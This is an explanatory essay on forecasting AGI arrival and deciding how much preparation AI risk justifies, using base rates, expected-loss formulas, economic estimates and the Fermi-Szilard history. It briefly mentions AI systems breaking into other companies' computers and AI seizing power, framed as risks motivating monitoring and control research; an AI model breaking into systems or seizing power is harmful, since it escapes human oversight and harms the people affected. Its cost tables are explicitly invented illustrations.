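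The Moon example also shows how much the estimate depends on when we start counting. The Greek writer Lucian described a voyage to the Moon in the second century, about 1,800 years before Apollo 11, but Robert Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926, only 43 years before the landing. If we treat AGI as an ancient ambition, we have to decide whether the first stories about artificial people count as attempts. It seems more reasonable to start when a field had tools that could plausibly do the job, as computers might for AGI. People could still disagree about that date. Davidson mostly uses 1956 but also tries 2000, around the time when the computing power needed to match a brain may first have become affordable. A late start removes most of the failures, which raises the estimate, particularly for someone who began with a high first-trial probability.

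No fact settles which reference class is right, so Davidson uses several and gives more weight to those that most resemble AGI. This is better than relying on one, but it works best if the classes have different faults, so that their errors partly cancel. He admits that he chose his four classes because he could get numbers from them, not because they were the most relevant. All four also reflect one person's judgment about what counts as ambitious or transformative.

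Failed projects are easy to leave out. Davidson's list of 11 research efforts contains only successes, though he says he tried to allow for this. A rough calculation shows how large the allowance might need to be. About half of the listed efforts succeeded within 75 years, which by itself suggests a first-trial probability of about 1/76. If there were also two equally serious, unlisted projects that never succeeded for every success, only one project in six would have succeeded within 75 years, and the probability would fall to about 1/376. Davidson's figure of 1/300 is equivalent to assuming about three missing failures for every two successes, which may or may not be enough.

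AI Impacts' study of sudden jumps had a similar selection problem. The remedy is to make the list from old documents before looking at what happened. Davidson suggests collecting technologies that people predicted between about 1850 and 1920, and that seemed wild at the time, then counting how many came true. Such a list would include projects that have since been forgotten. It would probably improve the estimate more than any refinement of the formula.

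### Is each year really another chance?

Another objection is that the chance of success in research changes over time, unlike the chance of winning with each new lottery ticket. Nobody could have flown a powered aeroplane in 1750, because there was no engine light enough. By 1900 there was, and the chance of success in any year was quite high. Likewise, AGI had practically no chance of arriving in 1957, though the basic model treats that as the most likely year.

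Davidson replies with a model in which AGI arrives only after several separate achievements, each with its own series of trials, are all complete. The chance of AGI is very low at first, rises for a few decades and slowly declines. If we keep the chance of success within the first hundred years at 25%, his estimate for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements, and to 6.9% with a hundred. The estimate rises because the model moves probability from the 1950s and 1960s, when we know AGI did not arrive, to later decades. The lottery assumption therefore matters less than it appears to, as long as we don't know how many achievements remain.

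If we do know what is still missing, the answer can be very different. Suppose three achievements are missing and researchers have worked on each for 64 years. Even Laplace's optimistic rule gives each a 20% chance within the next 16 years, so the chance of getting all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Someone who believes that AI still lacks, say, reliable memory, long-term planning and the ability to learn from few examples could use this to defend a very low estimate.

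The weak point is multiplying the three probabilities as if the achievements were independent, because they often aren't. Larger models and more training data improved translation, programming and mathematics at roughly the same time. If one new method could supply all three missing abilities, the chance would be closer to 20% than to 0.8%. The sceptic also needs to show that these abilities are missing, which requires studying today's AI systems instead of counting past projects.

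### Why current forecasts are so much higher

Recent forecasts put the probability of AGI far higher than the prior does. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that AGI exists before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The experts' two answers together imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median date for the "first general AI system" was October 2032 as of July 2026, based on forecasts from about 1,900 people.

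These forecasts use different definitions. The institute's is demanding, since AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. Davidson adds a condition to the usual definition of AGI, that the AI must cost no more than a human doing the same work. But the definitions probably can't account for most of the gap, which is very large:

| Event | Forecasters' chance | Prior with N = 300, v = 1 |
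|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2050 (experts) | About 40% | 6.1% |
| First general AI system by October 2032 (Metaculus) | 50% | 1.6% |

Most of the difference comes from evidence that the prior deliberately leaves out, such as test results, the rate at which models improve, and what AI can already do in mathematics and programming. The formula for revising odds shows how strong this evidence would have to be:

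Odds after the evidence = odds before × strength of the evidence

The strength of the evidence here means how many times more likely we would be to see it if AGI arrives by a given date than if it doesn't. The prior of 6.1% is equivalent to odds of about 0.065, and the experts' 40% to odds of about 0.67. Moving from the prior to the experts' view therefore requires evidence that is about ten times more likely if AGI will arrive by 2050 than if it won't. Moving from the prior to the Metaculus date requires evidence that is about sixty times more likely if AGI will arrive by late 2032.

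METR's time horizons have grown very quickly. If such progress would be common in the decades before AGI and rare otherwise, a factor of ten is large but reasonable. But expert systems and Deep Blue also looked like steps towards general intelligence, and AGI did not follow within a few decades of either. Someone who agrees with Marcus that success on individual tasks is weak evidence of general intelligence might choose a factor of two instead, which would give about a 12% chance of AGI by 2050.

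The factor of sixty is harder to defend because it concerns timing as well as direction. We would expect rapid progress in 2026 whether AGI were six or fifteen years away. To favour the earlier date so strongly, a forecaster needs some way to measure how much remains to be done. Davidson notes that base rates are little use when such a measure exists. Engineers could predict the number of transistors on a chip by extending a steady trend, without asking how often ambitious projects succeed. AI has steady trends too, but nobody knows what score on any test would amount to AGI.

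A prior that is too low could also explain part of the gap. Davidson's overall estimate, which includes the faster growth in researchers and computing power, was about 11% by 2050, according to Epoch AI. With that prior, the evidence would need to be only about five times as likely if AGI is coming by 2050 as if it isn't for the experts to be right.

Davidson recommends moving the prior towards the expert surveys as far as one trusts them. When he wrote in 2021, the surveys already gave higher probabilities than his prior. But it would be a mistake to raise the prior once for impressive test results and again because experts expect AGI soon, since the experts have seen the same results. Their forecasts are new evidence only to the extent that they know something else or judge the results better than we can.

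## How much preparation each comparison justifies

In early 1939 Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility", by which he meant a ten per cent chance. According to Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968), Szilard had asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, to tell Fermi that they should keep the idea secret because it might lead to bombs. Fermi answered "Nuts!", so Szilard and Rabi went to his office to ask why. When Fermi gave his figure, Rabi objected that ten per cent was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it". He said that if he had pneumonia and his doctor gave him a ten per cent chance of dying, he would get excited about it.

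Fermi and Rabi disagreed about how people should respond to a ten per cent chance, though Rabi did not dispute the number. People who agree on the chance of AGI can likewise disagree about how to respond to it.

### Was ten per cent a small chance?

In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (2013), Yudkowsky thinks Fermi's estimate of ten per cent was too low, because physicists had no physical reason to consider a chain reaction improbable. He therefore draws a different lesson from the exchange than the apparent one, that even an unlikely catastrophe deserves attention. He also suspects that Fermi was posing as a solemn doubter, and would have said one per cent if he had foreseen Rabi's reply.

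Szilard had a physical argument for expecting a chain reaction. Heavy nuclei contain more neutrons per proton than lighter ones, so the two pieces of a split uranium nucleus have too many neutrons and should release some. But nobody had yet measured whether fission released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. An estimate of ten per cent therefore looks low, but not absurd.

*Failures in technology forecasting?*, a reply to Ord and Yudkowsky, suggests that Fermi may have been well calibrated, since one in ten of the events a good forecaster gives a ten per cent chance should happen. A single outcome can't show whether he was. A reader commenting on the reply counters that a good estimate is of little use if the expert calls it "remote" and listeners hear "negligible". The reader adds that things would look very different if everyone knew that Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars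 meant a ten per cent chance. Rabi asked for the number, which still seems the best solution.

Yudkowsky thinks some dangers are too remote to deserve attention. He says that anyone who plans their life around a 1 in 10,000 chance of a huge payoff will almost certainly fail. *If Anyone Builds It* also says that a sufficiently remote possibility would not be worth thinking about, but that a ten per cent chance is not remote.

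### The expected-loss rule

Rabi's pneumonia example includes a probability and a loss, but a patient also needs to know whether any treatment works. Preparation is worthwhile if:

p × L × r > c

- p is the probability of the harm.
- L is the size of the loss if it happens.
- r is the share of that loss which the preparation removes.
- c is what the preparation costs, in the same units as L.

The product p × L is the *expected loss*. A comparison with an earlier technology mainly affects p, and someone who is unsure which comparison is right can take an average. In the following example all the numbers are invented. The chance in each row is the chance of a serious loss within twenty years if AI turns out to resemble that case:

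| AI turns out to be like | Weight | Chance of the loss | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The atomic bomb | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.150 |
| Cold fusion | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| Time travel | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Electricity | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.060 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.216 |

If L is 1,000 and a package of measures would remove 5% of the loss, the package is worth 0.216 × 1,000 × 0.05 = 10.8. Suppose this person then reads a persuasive article about AI hype and moves 0.25 of the weight from the bomb to cold fusion. Then p falls to 0.096 and the package is worth 4.8. This large change of mind cuts the justified budget by more than half, but a good deal of preparation is still worth its cost.

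To see which measures survive, we have to split the package up. Monitoring, safety research and emergency powers make up the package in this table, and a halt to the development of more capable AI is a separate option. The costs and shares are also invented:

| Measure | Cost | Share of loss removed | Worth if p = 0.216 | Worth if p = 0.096 | Worthwhile if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 0.5 | 0.01 | 2.16 | 0.96 | 0.05 |
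| Safety research | 2 | 0.03 | 6.48 | 2.88 | 0.067 |
| Emergency powers | 1.5 | 0.01 | 2.16 | 0.96 | 0.15 |
| Halt | 150 | 0.4 | 86.4 | 38.4 | 0.375 |

After the change of mind, monitoring and safety research are still justified, but emergency powers no longer are. Evaluating the package only as a whole would hide this, because it costs 4 and is still worth 4.8. The halt is not justified in either case.

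With these numbers, someone certain that AI is like the bomb should support all four measures, and someone certain that it is like electricity should support all but the halt. Someone certain that it is like cold fusion or time travel should support none. But a sceptic who gives cold fusion a weight of 0.9 and the bomb 0.1 has a p of 0.068, which is just enough to justify monitoring and safety research. The bomb adds more to p than cold fusion does, despite its smaller weight, because the chance of a loss is 25 times as high if AI is like the bomb.

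One objection is that nobody knows the right weights. The economist Tyler Cowen has argued that nobody can foresee the effects of AI, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press or fossil fuels, and that we should "take the plunge". *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, replies that being unable to predict something does not make it safe. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien ship approaching, our ignorance of its purpose would not reassure us.

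The same essay shows that base rates can support either side. People have made about a hundred major inventions since they began farming, and none has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near 0%. But about a dozen times, by the essay's count, a species has given rise to a more intelligent one that replaced it, which suggests a risk near 100%. Since neither figure deserves much trust, a practical response is to try several sets of weights and start with the measures that are justified under most of them.

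### Estimates from economics

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies similar reasoning to real money. His formula relates s, the share of income that society should spend on reducing the risk of extinction, to three quantities:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

- Effectiveness: at least 0.01, meaning that 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its level.
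- Risk: 1% over the next two decades.
- Value of life: about 180. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, which is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year.

The product is 0.018, so Jones concludes that spending at least 1.8% of GDP could be justified. In his full model, the best level of spending under his baseline assumptions is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, and the average across 10 million simulations with varied assumptions is 8.1%. None of these estimates includes any value for future generations. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he does not claim this was the right amount.

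In a third of Jones's simulations, however, the best amount to spend is zero. This happens when the following product is below 1:

(share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate) × (years available) × (value of removing that risk, in years of GDP)

His baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending is only a fifth as effective, the product falls to 0.6 and society should spend nothing. If the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the product falls to 0.3 and society should again spend nothing. The answer therefore depends on r as much as on p. Nobody has measured how much AI risk a year's GDP would remove, and the baseline figure of one half is a guess. Even 1% of American GDP is nearly $300 billion a year, which the small field of AI safety research probably could not spend well at short notice.

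Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year even if the risk is only about 1%, as LeCun believes. They call current underinvestment in safety "colossal", because the world spends close to 0% of its income on safety. But their calculation assumes that the payment makes AI certain to be safe, which means r is 1 in the rule. Their figure is therefore a limit on what to pay for a perfect remedy, which is not available.

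A result from computer security gives a lower ceiling. Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, an organization should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss on protection, because the last weaknesses are the most expensive to remove. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this limit to the control of AI agents. In the invented example, the expected loss is 216 before the change of mind and 96 after it, so the ceilings are about 79 and 35. The halt, at 150, is far above both. The result suggests that a large expected loss doesn't justify an equally large budget, though its assumptions may not hold for a danger to a whole society.

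### Act now or learn more first?

A measure that passes the test today might still be better left until later. The simplest check is to compare how long the measure takes with how much warning people can expect. If a system for verifying a treaty takes eight years to build and the first clear sign of danger comes three years before the danger itself, governments have to start five years before that sign appears. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened eleven years after the first American proposal for international control, longer than it took to get from the discovery of fission to the bomb.

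Forethought gives several reasons why some work cannot wait for better AI to do it:

- Treaties and institutions take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not make this much faster.
- Countries are setting rules for autonomous weapons now, and those rules may last.
- Rivals can agree to share power only while neither knows who will win. A country may prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of all of them, but a country that has already won has no reason to share.

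Other work can wait. Forethought gives the example of searching for new drugs by hand, which would be mostly wasted effort if AI soon makes the search much faster.

A little money can also settle a question before anyone has to spend a lot. In 1939 Szilard wanted to find out whether uranium releases neutrons when it splits. His wealthy friends asked how sure he was that it would work, so he borrowed $2,000 from a less wealthy friend, an inventor. He rented a gram of radium and had a block of beryllium sent from England. Together they gave off slow neutrons, so any fast ones had to come from the uranium. On 3 March he and Walter Zinn saw the fast neutrons after one afternoon's work. His wealthy friends were wrong to ask how sure he was, because an experiment like this is most useful when nobody is sure of the result.

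Another invented example shows when it pays to wait for information. A programme costs 8. It is worth 25 if AI turns out to be like the bomb and 1 if AI turns out to be like cold fusion, and the two are equally likely:

- Acting now gains 0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 1 − 8 = 5.
- Waiting until the answer is known, and acting only if AI is like the bomb, gains 0.5 × (25 − 8) = 8.5.

Waiting is better here unless the delay makes the programme at least 28% less valuable. But this assumes that a year of waiting will reveal which of the two cases is true. If nobody does the research that would tell them apart, waiting delays the programme without making the decision any better informed.

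Economists disagree about how society will learn what harm AI does. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) finds that if regulators learn about harms only from real use, faster adoption is generally better because problems come to light sooner. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) concludes that adoption should be gradual when society can learn about the risks over time. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) would let a regulator either release a system immediately or first test it in a restricted setting and use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it.

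Much of this disagreement depends on whether society can undo a mistake. Gans says the case for speed is stronger if it can. A hospital can stop using a bad scheduling program, so it may as well try one. Releasing a model's weights is permanent, so testing should come first, although the Hugging Face attack showed that tests can be dangerous too.

### False alarms

Someone who follows the expected-loss rule will often prepare for things that don't happen. If p is 0.216, the loss doesn't occur 78% of the time, and critics will then say that the money was wasted. But preparing isn't a mistake just because the loss didn't occur, and the same is true of buying fire insurance for a house that never burns down.

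Loss of trust is a more serious problem. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024) gives the example of a doctor whose patient wants to try 100 mg of an experimental drug. The doctor warns that nobody knows whether it is safe, and the patient takes it and is fine. If the doctor repeats the warning at each higher dose, the patient will be fine every time until a dose does harm, and by then the patient will have stopped listening.

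We can include this in the rule by adding the cost of lost trust, t, which society pays only if the harm doesn't come:

p × L × r > c + (1 − p) × t

In the example with p at 0.096, safety research is worth 2.88 and costs 2. It stops being worthwhile if a false alarm would lose trust worth more than about 0.97. But research can go on for years without anyone announcing a catastrophe. Dramatic public warnings and emergency restrictions risk far more trust, so they need better evidence.

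Forecasters can also reduce the damage by saying in advance what would change their minds. Forethought suggests agreeing on a trigger that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. The doctor could have said that the chance of harm at 100 mg was 5%, and named the symptoms that would be a reason to stop. Then a safe first dose would not have made the doctor look foolish.

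### When preparation does nothing, or makes things worse

Ng once said that he could see no productive way to work on the dangers of superintelligence. If he was right, such work would have achieved almost nothing, and the expense would not have been justified however likely disaster was. The best response is to spend a little on finding out how much the work can achieve. There is a case for expanding a modest research programme only if it produces methods that outsiders can show to work, not just papers.

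A measure with a negative r does harm, which is worse than just wasting its budget. A government that fears a rival's AI may rush to build its own, as Szilard wanted the Allies to do with the bomb, and this gives the rival a reason to hurry. A measure with an r of −0.02 does 4.3 units of damage when p is 0.216 and 1.9 when p is 0.096. The people most convinced that AI is like the bomb therefore have the most reason to oppose a measure that could start a race.

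Preparation can also concentrate power. Forethought expects that people could try to seize power with AI's help before AI can seize it alone, since AI can more easily help people who are already powerful. A law that lets a president take over data centres in an emergency might be what a president needs to do this. Forethought also notes that nearly all Americans would probably agree today that no small group should control the government, and that this agreement will be harder to reach once people can see who stands to gain. This is a good reason to write the limits on emergency powers early, with an expiry date and review by the courts.

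### Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as if God exists, because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite cost. The expected-loss rule has the same weakness if L can be as large as anyone likes. If L in the invented example rises from 1,000 to 1,000,000, the halt becomes worthwhile whenever p is above 0.04%. Even someone certain that AI is like cold fusion would then have to support the halt. Every comparison except time travel would lead to the same answer, so the argument would depend entirely on the size of L.

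*On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* compares arguments about AI risk with Pascal's wager and suggests that the people who make them are theologically motivated. Their motives don't affect whether the arguments are sound. The comparison is fair only if the risk is tiny, and many informed people think it isn't. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Davidson's cautious estimate of 8% for AGI by 2036 is not tiny either, though AGI need not end in disaster. Surveys like this are weak evidence for an exact figure, but they are reasonable grounds for not treating the risk as one in a million.

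The case also doesn't depend on an enormous L. Jones counts only people who are already alive. A 1% risk to a life worth $10 million is an expected loss of $100,000 per person, more than American GDP per head.

Yudkowsky adds that a small contribution to a large project is not a Pascalian bet if the project as a whole has a serious chance of success. One donation may change the chance of a good outcome by only a tiny amount, but that is true of any large project. He is also suspicious of rules that would guarantee inaction in a world that was in danger. One such rule would have dismissed Szilard on the grounds that most people who think the fate of the world depends on them are wrong.

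When p really is tiny, the rule gives no practical guidance. A halt may have a one in a million chance of saving humanity, but it may also have a one in a million chance of preventing an invention that would have saved humanity from another danger. Nobody can tell which chance is larger, so multiplying either by a huge loss doesn't show whether a halt is justified.

### From monitoring to a halt

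The case for monitoring depends least on which comparison is right. Monitoring includes independent tests of new models, compulsory reports of serious incidents, and investigations like METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic. It would provide a warning if AI is like the bomb and expose false claims if AI is like cold fusion. Only someone certain that AGI is impossible could consider it a waste, and even they might want to know about AI systems that break into other companies' computers. Like Szilard's experiment, monitoring also helps people judge which comparison is right.

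How much safety research is justified depends more on r than on the comparison. Methods that keep an AI agent within its permitted tasks would be valuable even if AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, because businesses need reliable agents. Much of the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would be valuable in that case too. Research on controlling a superintelligence is harder to justify to someone who expects AI to stay a normal technology, but it may take so long that people who expect a superintelligence cannot put it off.

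The case for emergency powers, such as the power to order a company to stop a training run, depends mainly on how suddenly the danger would arrive, because a slow change leaves time to pass ordinary laws. Forethought quotes Robert Kennedy's judgment that the United States would have taken a much riskier course in the Cuban missile crisis if it had been forced to decide within 24 hours. Emergency powers are also of little use without monitoring, because a government can't stop an incident that the company responsible has not yet noticed.

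The case for a halt depends most on the comparison, because its downsides are so large. Much of the harm would come from delaying AI's benefits, and economists disagree about how to weigh that delay. Growiec and Prettner find that society should accept a single, immediate risk of extinction from AI only if it is below 0.28%. Jones found earlier that much larger risks can be worth taking if AI also helps people live longer. Someone who expects AI to cure cancer soon should therefore count many deaths against a long halt. A halt's r also depends on other countries, since a halt in one country may remove little of the danger if its rivals continue.

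Deciding when a halt should end is also hard. The AI Futures Project has proposed capping the existential risk that each leading company may create, for example at 1% a month. A company that stayed at that cap for eleven months would create a cumulative risk above the 10% that alarmed Rabi. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows that a regulator can promise both a cap on risk and a deadline for ending the delay only if it knows that safety research is productive enough. Otherwise the deadline may arrive before the research has made AI safe enough to meet the cap.

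Preparing for a halt requires far less sacrifice than carrying one out. While companies continue to build AI, governments could develop ways to inspect data centres, agree on what would trigger a halt and decide who could end it. These steps would be worthwhile at a much lower p than the halt itself. They would also take years, which a government might not have once the trigger occurs.
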